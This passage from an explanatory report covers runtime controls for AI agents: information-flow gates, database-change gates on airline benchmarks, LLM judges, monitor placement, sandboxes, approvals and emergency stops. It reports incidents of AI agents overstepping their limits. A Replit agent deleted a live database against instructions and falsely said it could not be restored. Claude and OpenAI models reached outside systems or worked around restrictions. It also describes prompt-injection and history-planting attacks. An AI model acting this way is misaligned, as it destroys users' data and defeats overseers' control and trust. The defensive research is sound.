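This rule blocks an action that sends something outside the organisation if both untrusted input and secret data may have influenced it. Further rules define an event as "tainted" if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label stays with the data through any number of summaries and messages. Every evaluation ends with a definite verdict, and in a customer-service test the median check took less than a millisecond.

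A model's output may depend on anything in its input, so FORGE links each new message to the entire conversation before it. Everything the agent does after reading one untrusted email is therefore tainted. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies for handling this. The information-flow policy forbids all consequential actions after the agent has read untrusted content. The provenance policy checks separately for each action whether the user requested it and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. They ran both on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, repeating the user's request after each batch of tool results as a basic defence.

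| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| With a tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| With FORGE, information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| With FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The same engine enforced both policies, so the gap of 29 percentage points in completed tasks comes from the rules. The assistant completed about as few tasks under the information-flow policy as CaMeL did in other studies, which suggests that strict rules about untrusted data also explain much of CaMeL's drop in completed tasks. The tool filter, in which a model picks the permitted tools from the user's request, is a reasonable lightweight alternative where a few successful attacks are tolerable, which is probably not the case for an assistant that can move money.

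FORGE can also require approvals. In a system of five agents that look for drug side effects, each agent needed a supervisor's approval before it queried a database of drug labels. In 15 trials without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, because a blocked agent received an explanation, requested approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct with or without FORGE, which increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds.

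The guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every action the policy covers and its graph includes every event and link the policy refers to. It does not cover a network connection that an agent opens by a route FORGE does not monitor. In the AgentDojo test, it also did not cover the agent's final message to the user, and the attacks that still had their intended effect did so through that message. The rules can also be wrong. FORGE can use a language model to translate a written policy into Datalog, but a person has to check that the translation is complete.

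### Testing rules on recorded runs

Developers can test a rule on old recordings without running an agent. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider. They applied the rules to recordings from two benchmarks using MonPoly, an existing program for checking rules about sequences of events. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the 483 attacks in STAC, which combines steps that look harmless individually to produce harmful results.

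They also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. None of the AgentDojo recordings contains an approval, because the user gives one instruction at the start and nothing after that. Every risky action therefore counts as unapproved, and a simple list of risky tools would give the same results. The recordings also have no timestamps, so they could not be used to test a daily payment cap.

A rule based on the recipient's origin did better. It flags a transfer only if the recipient has not appeared earlier in the account data. In the banking tasks, it flagged 24% of harmless runs, down from 44%, but it also caught fewer successful attacks, 70% instead of 79%. The figures for harmless runs are rough because there were only 25 of them, but pooling 700 runs from many models confirmed that the rule flags fewer harmless runs.

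The attacker can also write into the history that this rule relies on. The researchers planted one line in each flagged run, formatted like an entry in the account data and containing the attacker's account number. The rule then accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of these runs. After they changed the rule to trust only account numbers returned by the agent's own lookups, the planted line no longer worked in any run. Both versions of the rule gave the same results on the unmodified recordings, so only the attack revealed the difference. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup could still get an account accepted.

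## Checking each database change: an airline booking agent

A gate can stop a forbidden action and still leave customers without the help they are entitled to, so several teams have tested whether gates improve an agent's overall results. They used the airline tasks in τ²-bench, a public benchmark that simulates customer service. One team's gates raised the success rate substantially, while another's had no significant effect.

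### What the airline agent has to do

The airline part of *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has 50 tasks and a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent gets the airline's policy as text, six tools that read the database and six that change it. A second LLM plays the customer, following written instructions. In one task from the original τ-bench, which τ²-bench builds on, the customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent isn't allowed to change the flight because the ticket is in basic economy, but it can cancel the ticket and book a new one because the customer booked only 21 hours ago.

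The τ²-bench policy allows a cancellation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. The cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists before cancelling it. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) notes the policy's warning that "the API does not check" eligibility.

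After each conversation, the benchmark compares the final database with an answer key, and in some tasks it also checks that the agent gave the customer certain information. An agent that makes a forbidden cancellation fails the task, but the cancellation triggers no error message during the run.

The benchmark also has faults. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports known problems in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. Later versions corrected many of them, so scores from different versions are not comparable. The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% in the original retail tasks, with critical errors in 12%.

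### Measuring success on every run

Besides the average success rate, the benchmark reports pass^k, the measure of stable success introduced earlier (the chance that all k runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks). If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and C(c, k) is zero if c is smaller than k. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each.

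| Successful runs out of 5 | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

For the second task, there are ten ways to choose three runs from five, and four of them leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 0.4. Cubing the success rate instead would give 0.8³, or about 0.51, but this shortcut overestimates the true probability on average.

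### Gates that read the live database

In July 2026, Reddy, Challaram and Basu tested four deterministic gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*. Each is a small Python function that reads the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the current database. One gate checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation. Another checks baggage updates against the customer's allowance, and a third blocks any change to the number of passengers, which the policy never permits. The fourth blocks changes to records that the agent has not read.

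After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. If the gate crashes, the call goes ahead, so a bug in the gate could let a forbidden change through.

| Agent and runs per task | Success without gates | Success with gates | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 5 runs | 29.6% | 42.0% | 4.0 to 21.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, 15 new runs | 30.8% | 43.1% | 4.1 to 21.3 |
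| GPT-5.2, 5 runs | 61.2% | 71.6% | 0.4 to 20.8 |

The second row is a replication with new random seeds but the same 50 tasks, so it does not show how the gates would perform on other requests. The researchers did not replicate the GPT-5.2 result, which they describe as suggestive.

In the first experiment, most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked at least one call. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. GPT-4o mini also became more consistent, succeeding every time on 13 tasks instead of four (its pass^5 rose from 8.0% to 26.0%).

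Without gates, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. An operator wouldn't know to retry these runs, because nothing marks them as failures. Some silent failures may not involve a forbidden change, since an agent that fails to make a booking also leaves the database wrong without an error. If the 78% applies to the 176 failures in the first experiment, about 137 were silent. The gates added a net 31 successes.

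Reddy and colleagues also checked each gate's blocks against the answer key, counting a block as correct if the key did not contain the blocked change. They then removed one gate at a time from a set that included a fifth candidate, a gate for basic economy tickets.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Correct blocks | Change in success when removed, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% | −2 |
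| Read before changing | 90 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy (fifth candidate) | 18 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | +4 |

They attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate, the only gate whose removal lowered success. The drop was small, but the gate also correctly blocked 161 changes, with no mistaken blocks. The baggage gate was also deterministic, but its rule was wrong, and it blocked 40 changes that the answer key required.

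The cancellation gate was most useful against a customer who gave false information to get a cancellation. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. The researchers argue that a more forceful prompt could not help, because the customer misleads the agent about the facts. But the agent can look up the booking time, so an instruction to do so might help, though they did not test one.

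The agent can also fail a task after a gate correctly blocks a change. In another task, the agent kept being blocked by the same gate, never found a permitted alternative, and failed all five runs.

### Gates that read a summary of the conversation

Four months later, Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, reported much less success with gates. Im ran 2,160 episodes, each a complete conversation with one simulated customer, on all 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks. The agents were GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Im counted a database change as forbidden if it occurred in a task whose answer key contained no change. Without gates, the agents made forbidden changes in 60 of 540 episodes (11.1%), or 19.3% of episodes in the airline tasks and 0.8% in the retail tasks.

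In Im's gates, an LLM, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the policy and a digest of the conversation and judges each proposed change. Im added the gates one at a time. The first only records the judgement. The second sends a rejected change back to the agent for up to two new attempts, then lets the last attempt go ahead. Only the third can stop the change, by ending the conversation and handing the customer to a human.

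Im compared matched runs with no gates and with all three gates. In the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 mini made a forbidden change only in the run without gates in 11 pairs, and only in the run with gates in four. For GPT-4.1, both counts were nine. In the retail tasks, GPT-4.1 did worse with gates. Its decision on whether to change the database matched the answer key only in the run without gates in 17 pairs, and only in the run with gates in four. None of the eight comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests, but the airline tasks had only 150 pairs for each model, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

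Im traced two of the retail failures to the digest, which contained the last 20 messages, cut to 800 characters each. If these totaled more than 6,000 characters, the digest kept only the last eight messages. In one episode, a tool had returned a 1,304-character record that gave the order's status at character 950. The digest cut off the status, and the gate rejected a legitimate change five times because the status "is not confirmed by the conversation". In the other, the digest dropped the messages in which the customer had proved their identity, so the gate rejected valid requests three times, and the agent gave up.

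The 800-character limit truncated 59.4% of retail tool results but only 27.5% of airline results, which fits the worse outcome in retail. Im did not repair the digest and repeat the experiment, so truncation remains a probable cause, and it explains only part of the result. In the two traced episodes, missing evidence led the gate to block permitted changes, but the airline agents' problem was that forbidden changes still went through. The LLM must have approved some of these changes, or the gate must have failed to stop them for some other reason.

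### Why the two studies disagree

The two sets of gates have little in common beyond their position before a database change.

| | Gates on live data | Gates on a digest |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | fixed code | an LLM that reads the policy |
| Evidence | the proposed call and current records | the proposed call and a shortened conversation |
| After a rejection | the call never runs | only the full set of gates can block it |
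| Agents | GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.2 | GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
| Main outcome | share of tasks completed correctly | forbidden changes, and whether an expected change occurred |

Neither study varied these features separately, so they don't show which one matters most. The different outcome measures could by themselves explain why the results differ. An agent that changes the right booking in the wrong way fails under the benchmark's own scoring, but Im's measure counts it as a success because the task expected some change.

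A third experiment supports the use of exact rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compiled the airline policy into a gate and tested it on two open models. With the gate, Qwen3-235B's success rate rose from 39% to 54%, and the share of episodes with a wrongful change fell from 54% to 35%. None of the remaining wrongful changes broke a rule that the gate enforced. The gate made no difference to Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted a violation that the gate could catch.

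Text alone accounted for most of the improvement in Qwen3-235B's success rate. The rate was 52% when the software only showed the agent the relevant state, and 49% when it gave a warning that the agent could override. A developer who cares mainly about completed tasks might therefore choose only to improve the information in the prompt. Only the gate ensured that no change that broke its rules went through. This guarantee requires that code can determine whether each rule is met when the agent proposes the call.

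Zhang and colleagues also measured how a gate performs when its information is wrong. In simulated office projects, their gate stopped the agent from repeating finished steps or starting steps too early, and the agent completed 98% of projects without an error. They then corrupted the gate's record of which steps were done and which depended on others. With an average of 0.8 errors in the record per project, success fell to 72%, and with 6.5 it fell to 6%. Im's gates had access to accurate databases, but the digest left out some of the same kind of information.

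The timing of a refusal notice also affects the agent's reply. In the simulated projects, the gate at first sent the agent notice of a refusal only on the next turn, so in 70 of 86 refusals with Qwen3.6-35B, the reply read as if the work was done. When the notice came in the same turn, this happened in none of 89 refusals.

### When the tools already enforce the policy

The retail results show that a separate gate adds little when the tools already check the rules themselves. A retail customer can cancel an order only while its status is "pending", and the cancellation tool checks that status. If the agent tries to cancel a delivered order, the tool returns an error and leaves the database unchanged. Cao counted 32 such checks in the retail tools and 18 in the airline tools, although the airline policy is more complicated.

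When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the apparent drop came from a bug that blocked corrected attempts the tools would have accepted. A developer who controls the tools can put the rule inside them, which avoids having two versions of the rule that can conflict.

Some airline rules are hard to enforce anywhere in the system because the policy leaves their meaning unclear. The policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets but allows them on other tickets, and it allows basic economy customers to upgrade. It does not specify whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Cao found such gaps in seven of the 50 tasks. On these seven, three models succeeded in an average of 37% of runs, compared with 51% on the others, and their results varied more between runs.

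τ³-bench, a later release, allows the upgrade workaround in one task and refuses it in another. A developer who writes a gate has to choose one reading, and every customer then gets the same answer. That makes the agent more predictable even if the benchmark scores one of the answers as wrong.

### LLM judges that miss forbidden changes

A real airline has no answer key for its customers' conversations, so developers often ask an LLM to read the transcript and judge whether the agent did well. Im tested whether such verdicts match the benchmark's. GPT-4.1 mini gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged an episode twice, but its verdict matched the benchmark's on only 56.2% of episodes. It passed 92.3% of the episodes that the benchmark marked as failures.

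Im and a colleague then labelled 120 episodes by hand, including 11 forbidden changes, without seeing any automatic verdict. The table shows how judges that read the full transcript handled the forbidden changes, and how often those judges failed the 55 episodes that both people considered entirely correct.

| Judge | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct episodes failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
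| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |

Conversations with forbidden cancellations often ended politely and appeared successful. Giving the judges the policy did not help the weaker ones detect these cancellations, and it made the strongest one reject most of the good episodes as well.

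A much simpler check, which needs no model, compares whether the task expected a database change with whether one occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it could not have missed any, because Im's definition of a forbidden change requires the change to be unexpected. The check missed 29 of the 53 episodes in which the human labellers found something wrong with the decision to change the database. In 25 of those 29, the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

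The check also uses the benchmark's answers to determine what the agent should do, and a deployed service has no such answers. Im suggests that a company could specify for each type of request whether the agent should change the database. This would not be enough for cancellations, because the agent should cancel some tickets and refuse to cancel others, even when the request is the same. The company would have to work out eligibility from the booking, and code that can do this could also block the forbidden cancellation before it happens.

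The benchmark's scoring also misses violations that don't affect the database. For example, an agent might misstate the refund policy but still cancel the right booking. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) used GPT-5 to look for such problems in τ-bench runs by three models, and found violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark had scored as successes. Reclassifying those runs as failures lowered pass^4 to between 2% and 24%. The researchers gave GPT-5 the answer key as well as the policy and reviewed 131 cases by hand, but the exact percentages still depend on an LLM's judgement. Im's results with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that some of the flagged runs could have been acceptable.

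### Combining code with a model's judgement

Code cannot easily determine whether a customer agreed to a cancellation or merely asked about it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a decision gate called JevAct that uses a model for such questions. Before deployment, an LLM turns the policy into code checks and a list of yes-or-no questions. When the agent proposes a database change, the code checks the recorded facts, and a separate model, Kev-27B, estimates the probability that the answer to each question is yes. The gate treats an answer as no only if that probability is 5% or less.

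If the gate finds a problem, the agent gets an explanation and up to two chances to revise its proposal. The next proposal then goes ahead without a check, so JevAct can make a forbidden change less likely but cannot rule it out.

In the airline tasks, JevAct raised pass^3 for four of six agents and lowered it for two. GPT-4.1 went from 36% to 46%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 72% to 76%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 68% to 66%. A smaller experiment with GPT-4.1 separated the parts of the gate, with one run per task:

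| Version of the gate | Success |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Model questions only | 57.1% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Code checks and model questions | 72.0% |

For GPT-4.1, the code checks produced most of the improvement, and the last two rows differ by only two tasks. Just asking the agent to reconsider every change did not help, but with gpt-oss-120b as the agent, it raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%, as much as the full gate did. Some of a gate's benefit may therefore come from giving the agent a second attempt rather than from the accuracy of the gate's verdicts.

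JevAct did better on the benchmark's telecom tasks, in which the agent guides customers through repairs to their phone service. On these tasks, it also checks whether the agent is giving up before trying every required step. Pass^3 rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%. But the gain disappeared when a different model played the customer, so it may depend on how the simulated customer behaves.

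PolicyGuide (Kang, Yu and Hwang, *POLICYGUIDE*, 2026) is meant to keep the agent from proposing forbidden changes. An LLM first converts the policy into a graph of required steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting confirmation. Each time the customer writes, a second LLM identifies which steps are complete and instructs the agent on what to do next. PolicyGuard, an earlier system from the same group, checks only proposed changes. The table shows pass^4 with GPT-5.4 as both the agent and the checker.

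| Tasks | No guard | Fixed code checks | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46.0% | 52.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 59.6% | not tested | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 19.3% | not tested | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The large gain in telecom makes sense because the policy there prescribes long sequences of steps, and in many of them the agent doesn't change the database. A gate on database changes would never check those steps. The improvement in retail was small and not statistically significant.

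The fixed code checks, from a system called ToolGuard, made the airline agent more consistent but lowered its success rate per run from 64.0% to 57.5%. The agent became better at refusing forbidden changes, but its success rate on tasks that required a permitted change fell from 43.3% to 21.2%. So not every set of code checks written for this policy produces the gain that Reddy and colleagues reported.

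Kang and colleagues also tested PolicyGuide's graph without the outside checker, by putting it in the agent's own prompt. On the airline tasks, pass^4 was 48%, barely better than with no guard. An outside model that read the original policy without the graph reached 52%. The full system did better than both, which suggests that the agent benefited from having an outside checker track its progress, and that the graph made the tracking easier.

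PolicyGuide costs about $0.40 per conversation, whereas Kev-27B's checks in JevAct cost less than $0.002 per airline task. PolicyGuide is also advisory. It intercepts the first unauthorised database change after each customer message, but the agent can ignore the advice and make the change by immediately repeating the call. An airline could use PolicyGuide for the conversation and still put a deterministic gate in front of cancellations, since the database contains most of the facts needed to decide whether to allow them.

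## Actions that no check sees: coding agents with broad access

A gate on database changes works only if every change has to pass through it. The airline agent can alter a booking only by calling one of six tools, so its developers know where the gates belong. A coding agent has much broader access because it can write and run programs. A gate may check the command that starts a program but not what the program then does to files, databases or other computers.

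### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the company SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software in response to plain-English requests. He had spent nine days working with the agent on the app, which was for browsing a database of business contacts, according to an account reposted on a Spanish university blog as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The app and the database both ran inside Replit. Lemkin told the agent to stop changing the code, and later found that the agent had erased the database.

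The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin had instructed the agent not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots he posted that include a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". This requirement for human approval existed only as text. The agent still had permission to delete live data, so the deletion went through before Lemkin had seen or approved it.

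Lemkin also believed the agent's reply that nobody could undo the deletion. But The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that reverses database changes, and Replit recovered the data. In other replies, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but this is generated text and no better evidence of the cause than Grok's apparent quotations from its system prompt.

Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company introduced separate databases for development and live data, along with safer rollbacks, according to Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database*. With this separation, an agent can build and test an app without access to the records that customers use, so the same mistake would destroy only test data. Someone still has to apply finished changes to the live database, so the developer has to decide who has that permission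 and when.

### A connection that the prompt described as closed

A similar mismatch between what the prompts said and what the system allowed caused four incidents at Anthropic. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. As is standard in such tests, the models were running without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, so preventing access to real systems depended almost entirely on the network settings.

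Lemkin's agent did not follow an instruction, whereas the text in Anthropic's tests was a false statement about the environment. The false statement may have made the outcome worse. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that it may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it encountered were real. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction remains correct even if someone misconfigures the network. The instruction does not block access, so testers must also verify the network settings before every evaluation.

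Anthropic's search for such incidents also missed some transcripts at first. The company examined about 141,000 transcripts from tests that it believed could have been online, and found three incidents. It later found the fourth in one of the transcripts it had overlooked. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. Software picked out the 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

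### What a check can see from each position

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, measure how much of an agent's activity a check covers from different positions. They list 15 kinds of path, meaning routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call sent over the network. They then compare eight placements. One is a harness with no checks, three use a gateway, three put the check inside the harness, and one puts it in the kernel, the core of the operating system. (This kernel has nothing to do with the GPU programs of the same name.)

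A gateway, here meaning a separate program between the harness and its tools, can read the full content of every call routed through it. A check inside the harness can inspect the calls that the harness dispatches, and may also have information about their session. An operating-system monitor detects nearly all activity on the machine, including activity unrelated to the agent, but only as low-level events. In the Replit case, such a monitor might have recorded a connection to the database without showing whether the agent was reading one contact or deleting all of them.

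The table shows five of the placements. The last column counts the kinds of path that each placement should always check, based on an analysis of the designs. The count leaves out paths where this depends on how a system is set up.

| Position of the check | What it can inspect | Kinds of path checked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tools reached over the network | full content of the calls routed through it | 1 |
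| Gateway for all external tools | full content of the calls routed through it | 3 |
| Harness's permission system | tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | argument values | 5 |
| Operating system | file names, network addresses and history of running programs | 13 |

These are counts of routes, not shares of agents' actions. An assistant that can act only through a few tools behind a gateway might send all its actions along the one route that the gateway checks. A coding agent that can run any program is likely to use many more routes. Judging by the systems' documentation, Toyoda and colleagues place CaMeL, Progent and FORGE inside the harness. Their guarantees about payments and recipients therefore cover only calls that the harness dispatches, which may be enough for an email assistant but not for an agent with a command line.

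To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed the same 15 actions through a real harness under each placement. They didn't use a live model, so every run attempted the same things. The control under test logged its decisions, while a separate sensor in the operating system recorded what happened on the machine. They counted an action as checked if it had a matching decision, bypassed if it took effect without a decision, and prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network restriction, blocked it.

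Before each measurement, the control had to block a test action that its policy forbade. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked like one that misses everything.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the other eight were operations such as writing a file or opening a network connection. A gateway combined with the harness's permission system checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a control that works in the operating system, checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one of them, but it checked none of the tool calls.

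Together, the two approaches would presumably have checked 14 of the 15 actions, although Toyoda and colleagues did not run them together. The remaining action was one of two network actions, both of which were blocked by a network restriction tested with another placement. By contrast, in the analysis, the harness's permission system covers the same five kinds of path with or without a gateway in front of the tools. The gateway provides more information about calls that the harness already checks, but it doesn't cover any new ones.

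The 15 actions used only four of the 15 kinds of path, so the results for the other eleven come from analysis alone. The claim that five kinds of path escape every check above the operating system therefore rests mostly on analysis, since the runs used only one of those five. The figure of 13 for the operating system is also an upper limit. The analysis counts tool calls as visible from ActPlane's position, but ActPlane missed them because a monitor detects only the events it is programmed to watch. ActPlane also failed to load on two other versions of the Linux kernel that the researchers tried.

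A gate that checks every deletion can still allow the wrong one, so full coverage does not guarantee effectiveness. The mistaken baggage rule in the airline tests showed this for another kind of change. The coverage experiment included no attacks and did not measure whether the policies were good. Its method is useful for testing a vendor's claims, because a customer can compare the actions a product reports checking with those the operating system recorded.

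### Least privilege, sandboxes and network limits

Some controls, such as least privilege, work without recognising the harmful action. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A database checks an account's rights on every command, so an account that can only read records cannot delete them, whichever program sent the command. For the Replit case, this is a more direct remedy than a better-placed monitor. It helps less when the task includes deleting some records, because the account then needs the right to delete, and a gate would have to check whether each deletion was permitted.

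A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where an agent can make mistakes without damaging anything important outside it. Network limits restrict which computers the agent can contact. Anthropic now tells organisations that test its models for cyberattack skills to use a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and to keep the access keys for that connection outside the sandbox. Exceptions are possible for tests that need the internet. Testers also have to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for solutions outside the permitted area.

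Anthropic and OpenAI have tightened permissions in their own systems. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes cutting standing privileges and arranging network controls so that compromising one component is not enough to gain internet access. The company had to pause many research jobs while it moved them to the new environments, at what it called "great cost".

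Sandboxes can have faults too. In July 2026, several OpenAI models got past their controls and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Anthropic then scanned its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of an outside system. Checking the settings before each run may therefore prevent more trouble than a stronger sandbox would.

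These restrictions also block legitimate work. A coding agent without internet access cannot download a software library it needs, and one without access to live data may be unable to reproduce a customer's problem. The security policies in *Permission Denied* lowered task success by several points even though every task remained solvable. Developers who find the restrictions too tight have an incentive to grant broad access just once, and they may then forget to withdraw it.

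### Whether people read what they approve

The harness can also pause and ask a person before it runs a command. If Replit had enforced Lemkin's approval rule this way, the agent could not have run the deletion without showing it first. Code can guarantee that an approval exists, as FORGE did for database queries, but not that the person understood the request. For example, an approval screen may show only a program's name and not what the program will delete.

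Approval also has the same gaps as the check that triggers it. If the harness requests approval for each tool call, it makes no request for an action that takes effect by another route, and adding reviewers doesn't change that.

A high approval rate does not show that a reviewer is careless. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The reviewer sees one harmful request every five days on average. Someone who approves everything without reading it makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. Their approval rate is 100%, and a perfectly careful reviewer's is 99.9%, so the rate barely distinguishes the two. A company could measure scrutiny by inserting harmless test requests that look dangerous and counting how many the reviewer rejects.

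Anthropic has described a related failure in reviewing automated alerts. Its monitors flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not report how often this happened, and judging a training environment is a different task from approving a command. However, the reviewers had a specific warning, which someone approving routine commands usually lacks. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

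Asking for approval less often should help. If the agent can work freely on a copy of the database and needs approval only for changes to the live one, 200 requests a day might become three or four. A person can read that many, and the harness can show in more detail what each would change and whether the change could be reversed. In new safeguards for its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic leaves the immediate decision to a classifier. If the classifier detects an attempt to leave the test environment, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, who can investigate afterward.

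### What Anthropic and OpenAI changed in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects as minimal and the behaviour as much less serious than the earlier cybersecurity incidents. But the tasks were more ordinary. They included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026). In most cases Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

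Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring were adequate. It thought some failures might have been avoided if the prompts had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. But customers give agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic combines clearer instructions with training and classifiers. Turning off the internet is a reasonable precaution in a test, but customers who need an agent to search the web or submit a form can't use one without internet access.

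OpenAI faces the same trade-off and varies its restrictions by stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers models from training to public release. As EconoTimes reports, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models test the barriers. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment. After that review, employees can give the model access to the internet and company systems, and OpenAI relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's own behaviour. The model and its safeguards must pass another review before public release.

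In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring on this scale takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. The system is a cascade, like Anthropic's classifiers, but its later stages are automated investigators that examine the agent's tool calls and any available reasoning over the whole run. This helps explain why it needs so much more computing than a classifier for conversations.

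### How quickly someone can stop an agent

An emergency stop is for cases where the other controls have failed. OpenAI needed one on 20 September 2026, when a research model gained limited internet access from its training environment. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first successfully queried an outside service, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

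Under OpenAI's August rules, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes. If those rules applied to this alert, the run continued for about two hours too long. OpenAI paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training that model.

OpenAI's current stop system, Control Room, connects all the jobs in which its research infrastructure runs models, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. If staff had been able to do this as soon as they acknowledged the September alert, the agent would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 40 minutes. A faster stop would not have shortened the 12 minutes before the alert. OpenAI now also automatically pauses research models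 that reach the internet, without waiting for a human decision. The September run was also supposed to stop automatically but did not, so such a mechanism needs regular tests.

Although 35 seconds is fast for halting a training run, an agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more in that time, and a single command can delete a database table sooner. Halting the model also does not restore data it has already deleted. A faster halt would probably not have saved Lemkin's contacts, whereas separate databases would have kept the agent from reaching them, and the rollback restored them.

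Developers who use a commercial model cannot install Control Room, but they can build a more limited way to stop an agent, such as the revocation rule in the payments assistant. That rule takes effect at the next call, but only for calls that pass through the gate. Withdrawing the agent's database password or closing its network connection also covers actions that bypass the gate.

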